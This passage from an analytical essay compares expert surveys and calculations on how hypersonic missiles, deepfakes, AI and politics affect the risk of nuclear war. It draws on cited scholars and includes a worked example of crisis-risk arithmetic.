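The 2026 roundtable in the Texas National Security Review does not rank the technologies either. Trinkunas and Lin, who introduced it, describe the contributors as "collectively pessimistic" about the short to medium term. They think technology threatens stability by rewarding those who strike first, making accidents and misunderstandings more likely, and affecting how leaders think. People under time pressure rely on mental shortcuts, and users of a new technology tend to swing between distrusting it and trusting it too much. A system that works as designed could therefore still lead to a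 bad decision, a risk the Hague survey's list of military tasks cannot capture.

Trinkunas and Lin also set out the opposite case. Precise long-range conventional weapons, for example, could give a leader an alternative to using nuclear weapons.

### How hypersonic missiles can top a survey and still be stabilising

Fetter and Sankaran disagree with what the surveys appear to show, arguing that nuclear-armed gliders should strengthen deterrence. Much of the disagreement comes from what each side compares. Fetter and Sankaran compare a glider with the ballistic missile it would replace, and find that the glider shortens radar warning time but makes retaliation more certain.

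The Hague survey had no such baseline. A glider that can destroy a silo is useful in a first strike, so an expert could reasonably give it a 5 even if a ballistic missile could do the same job. That expert could still agree with Fetter and Sankaran about what the glider adds.

Experts may also disagree because they have different target countries in mind. Fetter and Sankaran focus on long-range gliders aimed at the United States, which has warning satellites and submarines. An expert from South Asia might be thinking of a neighbour that relies on ground radar, where hypersonic missiles make a bigger difference.

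Some of the disagreement is real, though. Ellison and colleagues believe hypersonic missiles undermine confidence in a second strike, while Fetter and Sankaran believe nuclear gliders increase it. The calculations are better evidence than the survey on whether a first strike would work, because anyone can check the flight times and the number of gliders an attacker would need. The survey is more useful for learning what people fear. If two-thirds of a group of specialists think hypersonic missiles have a large effect on first-strike tasks, some officials probably do too.

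### A disarming strike or an unintended war

Rankings also depend on which kind of war an expert fears. An expert worried about a disarming strike will focus on missiles and satellites, while one worried about an unintended war will focus on hacked warning systems, forged orders and deepfakes. The Hague survey has no category for false alarms or misread attacks, although its questions about deception and communications come close to covering them. Favaro asked directly about false information, which helps explain why deepfakes and satellite jamming ranked as the greatest worry.

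Favaro cites the analyst Rebecca Hersman's suggestion that a crisis could pass through a "wormhole" from a minor incident to a strategic conflict instead of growing step by step. If so, a cheap deepfake could do more harm than an expensive missile. But a small incident can become dangerous without any new technology. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a bear set off an intruder alarm at a military base near Duluth, Minnesota, and alarms spread to other bases in the region. At Volk airfield in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, signalling that war had started. Trinkunas and Lin, who retell the story, say an officer recognised the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptor aircraft took off.

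Rankings also depend on how far ahead experts look. Favaro's experts looked ten years ahead, while Chyba considered technologies that countries might deploy within twenty. Hypersonic missiles are already in service, so they rank higher over a short period. No AI system is publicly known to be able to find most of an enemy's mobile launchers, but Chyba thought in 2020 that satellite networks large enough to support such a system were plausible within twenty years. Two experts could agree on all of this and still rank AI very differently if one was thinking about 2030 and the other about 2040.

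### Does politics matter more?

Kroenig doubts that new technology will affect the risk of nuclear war more than politics does, and expects new weapons in American and allied hands to reinforce stability. But America's rivals have no reason to trust its intentions. Krause and colleagues cite a report that Russia was alarmed when Americans merely suggested using stealthy drones for missile defence.

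Recent history gives Kroenig's broader point some support. In autumn 2022 the Biden administration seriously feared that Russia would use nuclear weapons on the battlefield in Ukraine. The danger came from the invasion and what President Putin stood to lose, not from a breakthrough in missiles or software. Trinkunas and Lin add that cyber attacks, hypersonic missiles and other new weapons have not so far contributed to nuclear escalation in that war. But Ukraine cannot threaten Russia's ability to retaliate, so the war is only weak evidence about a conflict between two nuclear-armed states.

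Krause and colleagues also describe political scientist Caitlin Talmadge's argument that new technology is only sometimes necessary for a war to escalate and hardly ever sufficient. Choices about how to use a technology often matter more than the invention itself. Chyba's example is the aircraft carrier, which Britain introduced in 1917 but long treated as a scout for its battleships, while Japan and the United States used carriers to transform naval warfare.

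Politics and technology can both matter because politics affects how often crises occur, while technology affects how likely a crisis is to lead to nuclear use. If, for illustration, two countries have a 2% chance each year of a serious crisis, and one crisis in 50 leads to nuclear use, the annual risk of nuclear use is one in 2,500. A technology that made each crisis twice as dangerous would raise it to one in 1,250. A political change that made crises five times as common would raise it to one in 500. Both together would raise it to one in 250. Politics has the larger effect here only because of the numbers chosen, and nobody knows the real ones. Surveys such as Favaro's cover only what would happen once a crisis had begun.

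The two steps also overlap. Favaro and the nuclear policy specialist Heather Williams later argued that technology has its main effect before a crisis, by making leaders too confident of military success. They gave Russia's invasion of Ukraine as an example. Technology can affect stability even when the advantage or threat that leaders perceive is not real. Ellison and colleagues say that in several private discussions, senior American officials could not name any Chinese AI programme behind their concerns about stability. Secrecy may partly explain this, but the officials' inability to name one suggests that politics can decide which technologies a government fears.

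Governments can also change a technology's effect by reorganising their own forces. Trinkunas and Lin suggest that if the United States gave up its silo-based missiles and relied on submarines and bombers, it could wait for nuclear explosions to confirm an attack before responding. A president would no longer face a two-minute decision about gliders heading for Minot. But an attacker would no longer have to use hundreds of warheads on the silos, and the United States would depend even more on its submarines staying hidden.
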